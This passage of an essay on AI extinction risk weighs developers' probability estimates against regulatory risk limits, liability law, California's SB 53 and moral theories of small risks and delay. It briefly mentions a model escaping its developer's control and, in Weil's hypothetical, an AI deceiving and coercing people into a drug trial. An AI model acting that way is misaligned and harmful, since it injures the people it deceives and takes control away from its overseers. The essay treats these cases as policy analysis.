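Under this rule, a developer who candidly puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% creates evidence against herself, while one who has never thought about the subject does not. Company lawyers might well advise executives to stop giving numbers. But silence would protect them only partly, because prosecutors can look for the same admission in internal messages and a court can find negligence without any admission.

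### Limits that regulators set in advance

Courts usually award damages after an accident, which is too late if the accident causes extinction. Safety regulators try to prevent accidents, and some have published the highest probability of an accident they will accept.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published its approach to such limits for nuclear power stations in 1988, and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE considers a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year unacceptable for workers in almost any job. For members of the public, who haven't chosen the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" for both groups. For a single accident that could kill 50 or more people, it considers a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year intolerable.

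A company must make any risk between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable "as low as reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. That is stricter than Hand's formula, which lets a company skip a precaution that costs more than the expected loss it would prevent. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on sites such as chemical plants, includes the view that judgments of gross disproportion should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

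The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. In practice it uses a figure of about 1 in 2 million a year. It also aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year.

The Federal Aviation Administration requires any failure that would make a large airliner crash to be "extremely improbable", which it interprets in its guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible faults of this kind, and divided that rate by 100 to get the limit for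 each fault.

The last column of the table shows what each limit would amount to over a century if the risk stayed the same.

| Regulator | Event | Limit | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 9.5% |
| HSE | Accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 2% |
| HSE | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1% |
| HSE | Death of a given person, "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million a year | 0.01% |
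| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Serious damage to one reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Sudden death of a given neighbor of a reactor | About 1 in 2 million a year | 0.005% |
| Federal Aviation Administration | One type of fault that makes an airliner crash | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 0.09%, if it never landed |

The aviation limit looks by far the strictest because it is set per hour of flight, and a century contains about 877,000 hours. An airliner that flew nonstop for that long would have roughly an 8% chance of crashing because of one of its 100 possible faults.

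A 5% chance that AI causes human extinction over the next century would mean that each person alive faces a risk of about 1 in 1,950 a year. That is five times HSE's limit for the public and more than twice its limit for accidents that kill at least 50 people. A 0.1% chance is about 1 in 100,000 a year, which HSE would tolerate only if the company had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. A 0.01% chance, or about 1 in a million a year, just reaches HSE's broadly acceptable level but is still twice what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for.

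So the figure attributed to LeCun is about what a developer would need to believe before treating the risk as negligible under HSE's limit for individuals. Even that limit may be too lenient, because it doesn't account for everyone dying at once. Engineers sometimes extend HSE's limit for large accidents by lowering the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Extinction would kill 166 million times as many people as an accident with 50 deaths, so the limit would fall from 1 in 5,000 a year to about 1 in 830 billion. HSE never intended its figure to be extended that far, and nobody could show that a new technology met such a limit. Still, a regulator that treated extinction consistently with a factory explosion would have to set its limit far below 1 in 5,000 a year.

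### Why these limits are only a rough guide

Engineers can usually support their figures with measurements. They can measure how often an aircraft's parts fail, even though nobody has observed one type of aircraft for billions of flight hours to see how often the whole aircraft does. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A developer's 5% estimate is an opinion that isn't based on such measurements.

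Although this difference is a good reason not to treat 5% as if a regulator had calculated it, it hardly justifies a developer doing less than an aircraft manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration wouldn't let a manufacturer sell a plane if the manufacturer said nobody could estimate the chance of a crash, because manufacturers have to show that their planes are safe enough. AI developers in the United States don't need a license of this kind to release a model.

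The yearly figures are also correct only if the risk stays constant, which is unlikely if the danger comes mainly when AI first becomes more capable than people. If the whole 5% risk fell within ten years, it would average about 1 in 195 a year, fifty times HSE's limit for the public.

Regulators set limits for one factory, reactor or type of aircraft, but the 5% usually covers every AI company in the world, which could make a single developer's position look better. Divided equally among five companies, the 5% comes to 1% each over the century, or about 1 in 9,950 a year, almost exactly HSE's limit for the public. But people would still face the combined risk from all five, and a regulator who looked at each company separately could overlook it.

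HSE consulted widely before it published the 2001 version of its approach. It reports that respondents accepted the approach as "universally applicable" and found no area where the criteria would cause difficulties, though presumably few of them were considering superintelligence. The principle of reducing a moderate risk as far as is reasonable would transfer to AI more easily than the numbers, because a developer can compare two precautions without knowing the exact size of the risk.

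### New AI laws without a numerical limit

Lawmakers who have recently regulated advanced AI have specified how bad a catastrophe must be, but not how likely. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something of a certain kind, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

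HSE's limit and California's law both use a figure of 50 deaths, but only HSE sets a maximum frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year. California instead requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. A company that considered a 5% risk acceptable would not break any numerical limit in California's law, but it would have to explain its approach publicly.

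The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable risk" is close to the language of negligence. After negotiations with the governor, legislators replaced much of the text with wording modeled on California's law and dropped the ban.

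Extinction would easily meet either definition, but severe disempowerment might not, because people could gradually lose control over their future without 50 of them dying in any one incident.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who believed that her company's new model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe couldn't lawfully tell the public that it was perfectly safe. The rule wouldn't stop her from speaking optimistically about AI in general.

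### Suing over a catastrophe

Even if a developer breaches a duty of care, the people it harms may be unable to hold it liable. Law professor Gabriel Weil gives one reason in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). To prove negligence, a victim normally has to identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken. But if nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, the only such precaution may be not to build it, and courts seldom ask whether a company should have undertaken an activity at all. Weil would therefore make developers of advanced AI strictly liable for some harms, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful.

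A victim must also prove that the developer caused the harm. That would be fairly easy if a company's model attacked a hospital while carrying out the company's own instructions. It is harder if a stranger downloaded the model, removed its safeguards and used it to make a weapon. In a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey say it is quite uncertain how American courts would treat harm from models that third parties had altered or misused. The developer might also argue that the attacker could have done the same damage with another company's model.

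The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that the threat of a lawsuit gives people too little reason to be careful if they could cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.01% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A selfish company would refuse to spend $200 million to eliminate the risk, even though this would prevent fifty times as much expected damage. Menlove, similarly, had insured his own property but not his neighbor's cottages, and one of the judges thought this was why he was willing to chance it.

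Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that has to run a trial of a risky new drug and can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. People injured in the trial could sue for their injuries. But the system's behavior would also show that the developer had released something it couldn't control, and that a more ambitious system might have done far worse. Weil would let the jury add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

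Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which no company could pay, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident that reveals the same fault. The expected damage from the catastrophe is $100 million. If the developer had to pay an extra $1 billion after the small accident, its expected payment would also be $100 million, and it would have a financial reason to fix the fault before either happened.

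American courts would have to change their rules to do this, since they usually reserve punitive damages for people who acted maliciously or recklessly. Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. They would lack evidence, like everyone else who has tried, and might have little to rely on except estimates by the company's own staff.

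## When a small chance of catastrophe creates a moral duty for a developer

A developer may have a moral duty to take precautions even if no court could enforce it. How large a risk creates such a duty depends on which moral theory is right, so this section applies the main theories to three hypothetical developers who all say "I don't believe it will happen". The first gives human extinction a 10% chance, which is close to the researchers' latest median. The second gives it 0.1%, close to the careful skeptics' estimates, and the third gives it 0.01%, close to the number attributed to Yann LeCun.

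### The shipowner who believed his ship was safe

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have warned him it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and puts aside his suspicions about the builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

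Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He objected to how the owner came to his belief, by stifling his doubts when he could have had the ship inspected, and said the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had never sunk. The farmer Menlove, by contrast, lost in court for his conduct, because a prudent person would have taken down the haystack.

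A developer who puts the risk at 0.01% isn't necessarily less to blame than one who puts it at 10%. She may have reached the lower figure by studying the evidence carefully, or by avoiding her own company's test results. If she reasons that every earlier model turned out fine, she is like a shipowner who trusts a ship because its past voyages were safe. Those voyages are weak evidence that the ship can carry twice the load, and a new model may be far more capable than the old ones. If she owns shares in the company, she should also ask whether she would accept equally thin evidence that the model was dangerous.

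Clifford went on to claim that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James objected in 1896 that people sometimes have to decide before the evidence can settle a question. A developer might make the same argument about superintelligence. But James was mainly defending religious faith, where believers take most of the risk themselves, while Clifford's shipowner was risking other people's lives.

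### Multiplying the probability by the harm

On the expected-harm view, Hand's comparison of a precaution's burden with the harm it would prevent on average is a moral test as well as a legal one. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a page on a website about utilitarianism, explains that on this view a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is better than saving one person for certain, even though it will probably save nobody.

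Suppose that a precaution costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction, however large the risk is.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83 million | $12 |
| 0.1% | 830,000 | $1,200 |
| 0.01% | 83,000 | $12,000 |

US agencies often value a life at $10 million, and by that standard all three developers should take the precaution. A stricter test is to compare the precaution with the best health charities, which the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates save a life for roughly $5,000. Someone who could spend the $1 billion on anything, and who counted only people alive today, should choose the precaution at a probability of 10% or 0.1%, but should fund charities such as those that distribute mosquito nets at 0.01%. If they also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent, they would choose the precaution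 at 0.01% too. In practice, companies that skip a precaution seldom give the savings to such charities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, a more general version of this reasoning, as the prevailing account of rational choice. It lists values with no upper limit among the theory's main problems. Suppose a stranger asks a developer for $10 to buy a charm that he says will prevent human extinction. If she thinks there is a one in a billion chance that he is right, the charm would save 8.3 lives on average, so she apparently ought to pay.

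### Risks small enough to ignore

Most people would ignore the stranger, and some philosophers think they would be right. The French naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 that a reasonable person may treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 as zero (English translation in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). This was about the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next 24 hours, which men of that age don't normally worry about. Two of the developers give probabilities far above Buffon's threshold, and the third gives 0.01%, which is equal to it.

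The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed that people ignore this danger but attributed this to thoughtlessness. He asked whether we would feel easy if a public lottery were choosing someone for immediate death and our name were on one of the 10,000 tickets. The risk also adds up with repetition, so a man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year.

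Nobody has found a good reason for choosing one threshold over another. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli told Buffon that Buffon's own reasoning supported a threshold of 1 in 100,000, because people who are already ill do fear dying that day. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old actuarial treatise, calls any such fraction arbitrary and notes that Condorcet got a very different number by another method. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argued that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. He put his threshold at roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion, about 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, so none of the three developers could use it to ignore the risk.

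Nicholas Smith defended a similar view in 2014 by comparing decisions to engineering. No carpenter can cut a table leg to an infinitely precise length, so some tolerance is necessary, and Smith thinks the same is true of probabilities. This is a good reason to ignore some extremely small chances, but it doesn't show that 0.01% is small enough to ignore.

A threshold also creates problems wherever it is set. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that whether an outcome falls below the threshold can depend on how finely it is described. The developer at 10% could list 2,000 detailed ways for AI to cause extinction, each with a 0.005% chance, and ignore every one. They describe a fix called tail discounting, which ignores the worst outcomes only if their combined probability is below the threshold, so the 10% would count however she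 divided it. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either still lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate decisions or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Barrington (2022) raises another objection in *Deontological decision theory*, which is that people who use a threshold become indifferent to any risk below it. A developer who puts the risk at 0.009% and ignores anything under 0.01% would see no reason to reduce it to one in a billion, even if doing so were free. She would also be indifferent between a 0.009% chance of killing one person and a 0.009% chance of killing everyone.

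Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of handling tiny probabilities has some unwelcome result. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then offers 100 years for another 0.1% cut in the chance, and keeps making such offers. Each exchange looks worthwhile because it multiplies the prize by ten. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything, and dies that night.

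Someone who approves of every exchange is "reckless", because they give up a certain good for almost no chance of a vast one. Someone who stops at some point is "timid", because no increase in the prize, however large, would persuade them to accept a slightly lower chance of getting it. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

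People who ignore small risks are timid in this sense, and timidity can also be hard to defend. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers a clearly better version that saves 10,000 when it works, except that in 1% of those cases it saves only 999. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to prefer the original machine, even though each change was an improvement.

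The paradox is much less troubling at the probabilities developers give. In the devil's game, the ticket's chance of working falls to 10% after about 2,300 exchanges, to 0.1% after 6,900 and to 0.01%, or one in 10,000, after 9,200, with more than 40,000 exchanges still to go. A developer can be unsure what to do about one chance in 10²¹ and still be confident that one in 10,000 matters.

Probability may not be the right test for whether a risk is negligible. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith adds another measure, "normic risk", which roughly depends on how abnormal things would have to be for the harm to occur. Winning a lottery isn't abnormal, however unlikely it was, but all of a car's independent brakes failing together is. On this approach, a developer would have a better case for ignoring the risk of a catastrophe if it would require several well-tested safeguards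 to fail in unusual ways than if she had only assigned it a low probability.

### Justifying the risk to the people who bear it

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that adding up harms and benefits overlooks who bears the harms and who gets the benefits. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but says the right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car. Hansson allows people to expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from having roads.

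T. M. Scanlon holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He considers each person's objection separately, so a small risk to each of a billion people doesn't add up to a huge objection.

When the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, this approach can be more lenient than the expected-harm view. An American has about that chance of dying on the roads in a year, and people might reasonably accept it once in return for an AI that cures diseases. At 10%, the developer would be exposing everyone, including people who may get little from AI, to about a thousand times that risk. At 0.1%, she would have to show that those people do share in the benefits and that she has already removed whatever danger she reasonably can.

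A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent does wrong even if the operation was worth the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom makes a related complaint about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else on whether Haggstrom survives to 65.

Developers can't ask each of 8.3 billion people to accept the risk, and if everyone had a veto, nobody could build anything risky. Elected governments could accept the risk for their citizens, as they do when they license nuclear power stations. But a government can't make an informed decision if developers don't tell it what they know, and no government can accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries.

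### If delay also kills

The main reply to this argument is that AI could save a huge number of lives, so holding it back would kill people too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and aging, and he thinks superintelligence might cure both. He compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, described the argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*.

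Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, he assumes they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, and so would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

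(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33%. All three developers are well below either figure.

The choice is seldom between having superintelligence now and never having it, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. On his assumptions, people face a 2.5% annual risk of dying before superintelligence can help them. The table applies his formula to the three developers and shows the longest delay worth accepting, even if waiting removed all the risk of catastrophe.

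| Chance of extinction | Longest worthwhile delay if AI adds 1,360 years | Longest worthwhile delay if AI adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 years | 14 years |
| 0.1% | 15 days | 44 days |
| 0.01% | 1.5 days | 4.4 days |

If a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, this is a serious argument against a long pause, but not against a two-week test that would remove most of the danger.

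In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is usually to move quickly until very capable AI exists, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest during the pause, because researchers can study the real system. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to release early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

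The argument depends heavily on counting only people who are alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the chance that those generations never exist. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately. In a preface to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he warns that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. He also appears to have written a reply to one of the paper's readers on the forum LessWrong, saying that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct.

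In Bostrom's simplest model, 1,400 years of life are also 35 times as good as 40. He acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. When he allows for this caution, the recommended delays get longer, though not dramatically.

### How much risk economic growth could justify

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a different benefit, higher living standards. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year of use. Society should go on using it until

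*v* = *g*/δ,

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones estimates that *v* is about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. Here *g*/δ is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, where doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, *g*/δ is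 only 5, and society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off.

In his second model, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Benefit of AI if people survive | Nearly logarithmic utility | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
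| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth adds little to well-being, because there is a limit to how much well-being consumption can bring. That limit doesn't apply to longer life. So the developer who puts the risk at 10% should go ahead if AI will halve the death rate, but not if it will only make people richer, unless utility is close to logarithmic. Jones finds the logarithmic case unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

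The developers' estimates of 0.1% and 0.01% are below every figure in the table. But if AI doesn't lengthen life, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as society gives the distant future more weight. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree.

Jones leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. His figures apply once nobody can reduce the risk further, so a developer can't use them to justify skipping a precaution. Tom Houlden added safety progress to the model in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024). After correcting an error in his code, he reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

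Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger gambles. An executive who hopes AI will save her own life may therefore be a poor judge of how much risk everyone else should take.

### From the industry's risk to one person's share

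The risk discussed so far is from AI as a whole, which thousands of people help to build. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5%, or 415 million expected deaths, and 10,000 people contribute equally. Each person's share is then 41,500 expected deaths. If 99% of that would happen without them because someone else would do the work, the figure falls to 415.

| Chance of extinction | Equal share of expected deaths | If 99% would occur anyway |
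|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83,000 | 830 |
| 5% | 41,500 | 415 |
| 0.1% | 830 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 83 | 0.83 |

The 10,000 and the 99% are invented figures, and people don't contribute equally to the risk. A payroll clerk and the inventor of a new training method affect it very differently, and a good safety researcher may reduce it.

Derek Parfit explained the mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A flood threatens 100 trapped miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that would save them. A woman could be one of the four, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she goes, a fifth person will take her place on the platform. Her equal share of the rescue would be 25 lives, but she should clearly save the ten, because the miners will survive without her.

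Individual effects can also add up to more than the total. If all four rescuers are needed to save 100 people, each of them makes the difference between 100 deaths and none. So a developer should ask how much the chance of catastrophe would change if she acted differently. An engineer who notices a dangerous fault that everyone else would have missed could change it by far more than a ten-thousandth.

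Most contributors will change the risk only slightly. If 10,000 people share the 5% risk equally, each share is one chance in 200,000, far below Buffon's threshold. But if they all ignored their shares, nobody would do anything about the 5%. Parfit gave the example of engineers who ignore any fault with a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear disaster on a given day. If there were many reactors, each with many such faults, a disaster would soon happen.

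### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Developers often defend their work by saying that others would do it anyway. Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. On the first day, each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch. Later the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the larger harm.

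That answers a developer who says her contribution is too small to matter, but not one who says a replacement would do the same work. Glover took the second excuse more seriously. If the result would be the same, refusing does no good unless it has some other effect, such as encouraging others to refuse.

But a developer who quits is seldom replaced by someone just like her. A company usually hires the person it thinks will do the job best, so the next candidate may be slower or less able. The replacement might also be less careful, which is a reason to stay. Neel Nanda's condition for staying at Google DeepMind is similar, since he requires that his work reduce the danger. A developer who stays for this reason should be able to name something she has made safer.

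Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but they have still murdered him. Parfit explained that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Two AI companies are in a similar position if each builds a dangerous system because the other would have done so.

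This reply works better against companies than against an employee whom any of a thousand applicants could replace, since the applicants haven't yet done anything. It doesn't show that a careful company should drop out and leave the field to a reckless one. But a company that says it can't stop alone has a strong reason to seek an agreement under which everyone stops. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could also pause and use its lead for extra safety work, and that such a pause is less likely to backfire than one imposed by governments. He estimates that any current lead is only a few months, so this could justify a short delay but not a long one.

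### What a developer may owe

A developer has options between carrying on as usual and resigning. The less burdensome a precaution is, the smaller the risk that can justify it. The table is a reasonable reading of what the theories imply together, though no single theory determines every entry.

| Possible duty | At 10% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
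| Disclose what she finds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spend on safety | Yes, heavily | Yes | Yes, if the measures are cheap for the risk they remove |
| Support regulation | Yes, including limits on development | Yes, at least on testing | Probably, on testing and disclosure |
| Slow down | Yes, if the time makes AI safer | Briefly, for useful tests | Rarely for more than a few days |
| Stop | Disputed | Probably not | No |

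Investigation is worthwhile even at 0.01%, because a low credence may conceal a small chance of a serious fault. Suppose a developer is 99.9% sure that a system is harmless but thinks there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw that would give it a 10% chance of killing everyone. Her overall credence is

0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If a test can find the flaw, running it will either reassure her or leave her with a 10% risk that she can still avoid. Clifford would add that she has no right to her confidence without the test.

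Disclosure is also a fairly small burden, and it is especially important on the consent view, since people can't accept or reject a risk they don't know about. A developer doesn't have to publish everything. If a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, the developer should tell the authorities about that ability without releasing the instructions.

Spending on safety and supporting regulation cost more. Regulation also binds rivals, which weakens the excuse that someone else will build the technology anyway. But a developer doesn't have to support every proposal. Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm, such as moving the work into secret military programs or to less careful countries. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% could reasonably oppose a moratorium while supporting compulsory safety tests.

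The benefits defence is strongest as an argument against slowing down. In Bostrom's simpler timing model, a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should wait only if safety work is reducing the risk by more than about 20% a year. If the developer puts it at 0.1%, the risk would have to halve about every ten days. Someone who gives weight to future generations would wait even if safety improved much more slowly, but would gain nothing from a delay in which nobody made AI safer.

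A duty to stop is the hardest to establish. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a follower of Hansson could say that a developer must stop unless the people at risk have some say and a fair share of the benefits. Stopping is also better on Jones's figures if AI would make people richer without lengthening their lives, unless utility is nearly logarithmic. Continuing is better on Bostrom's figures, and a developer might add that a more reckless company would take her place if she stopped. If the chance is 0.01%, even a developer who rejects Bostrom's assumptions could reasonably continue, provided she has looked for the flaw.

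A person's options also depend on her job. A chief executive can delay a release or pay for more tests. A junior engineer usually can't, but she can report a fault, refuse to sign off on a test she thinks is inadequate, and tell her managers how likely she thinks a catastrophe is and why.
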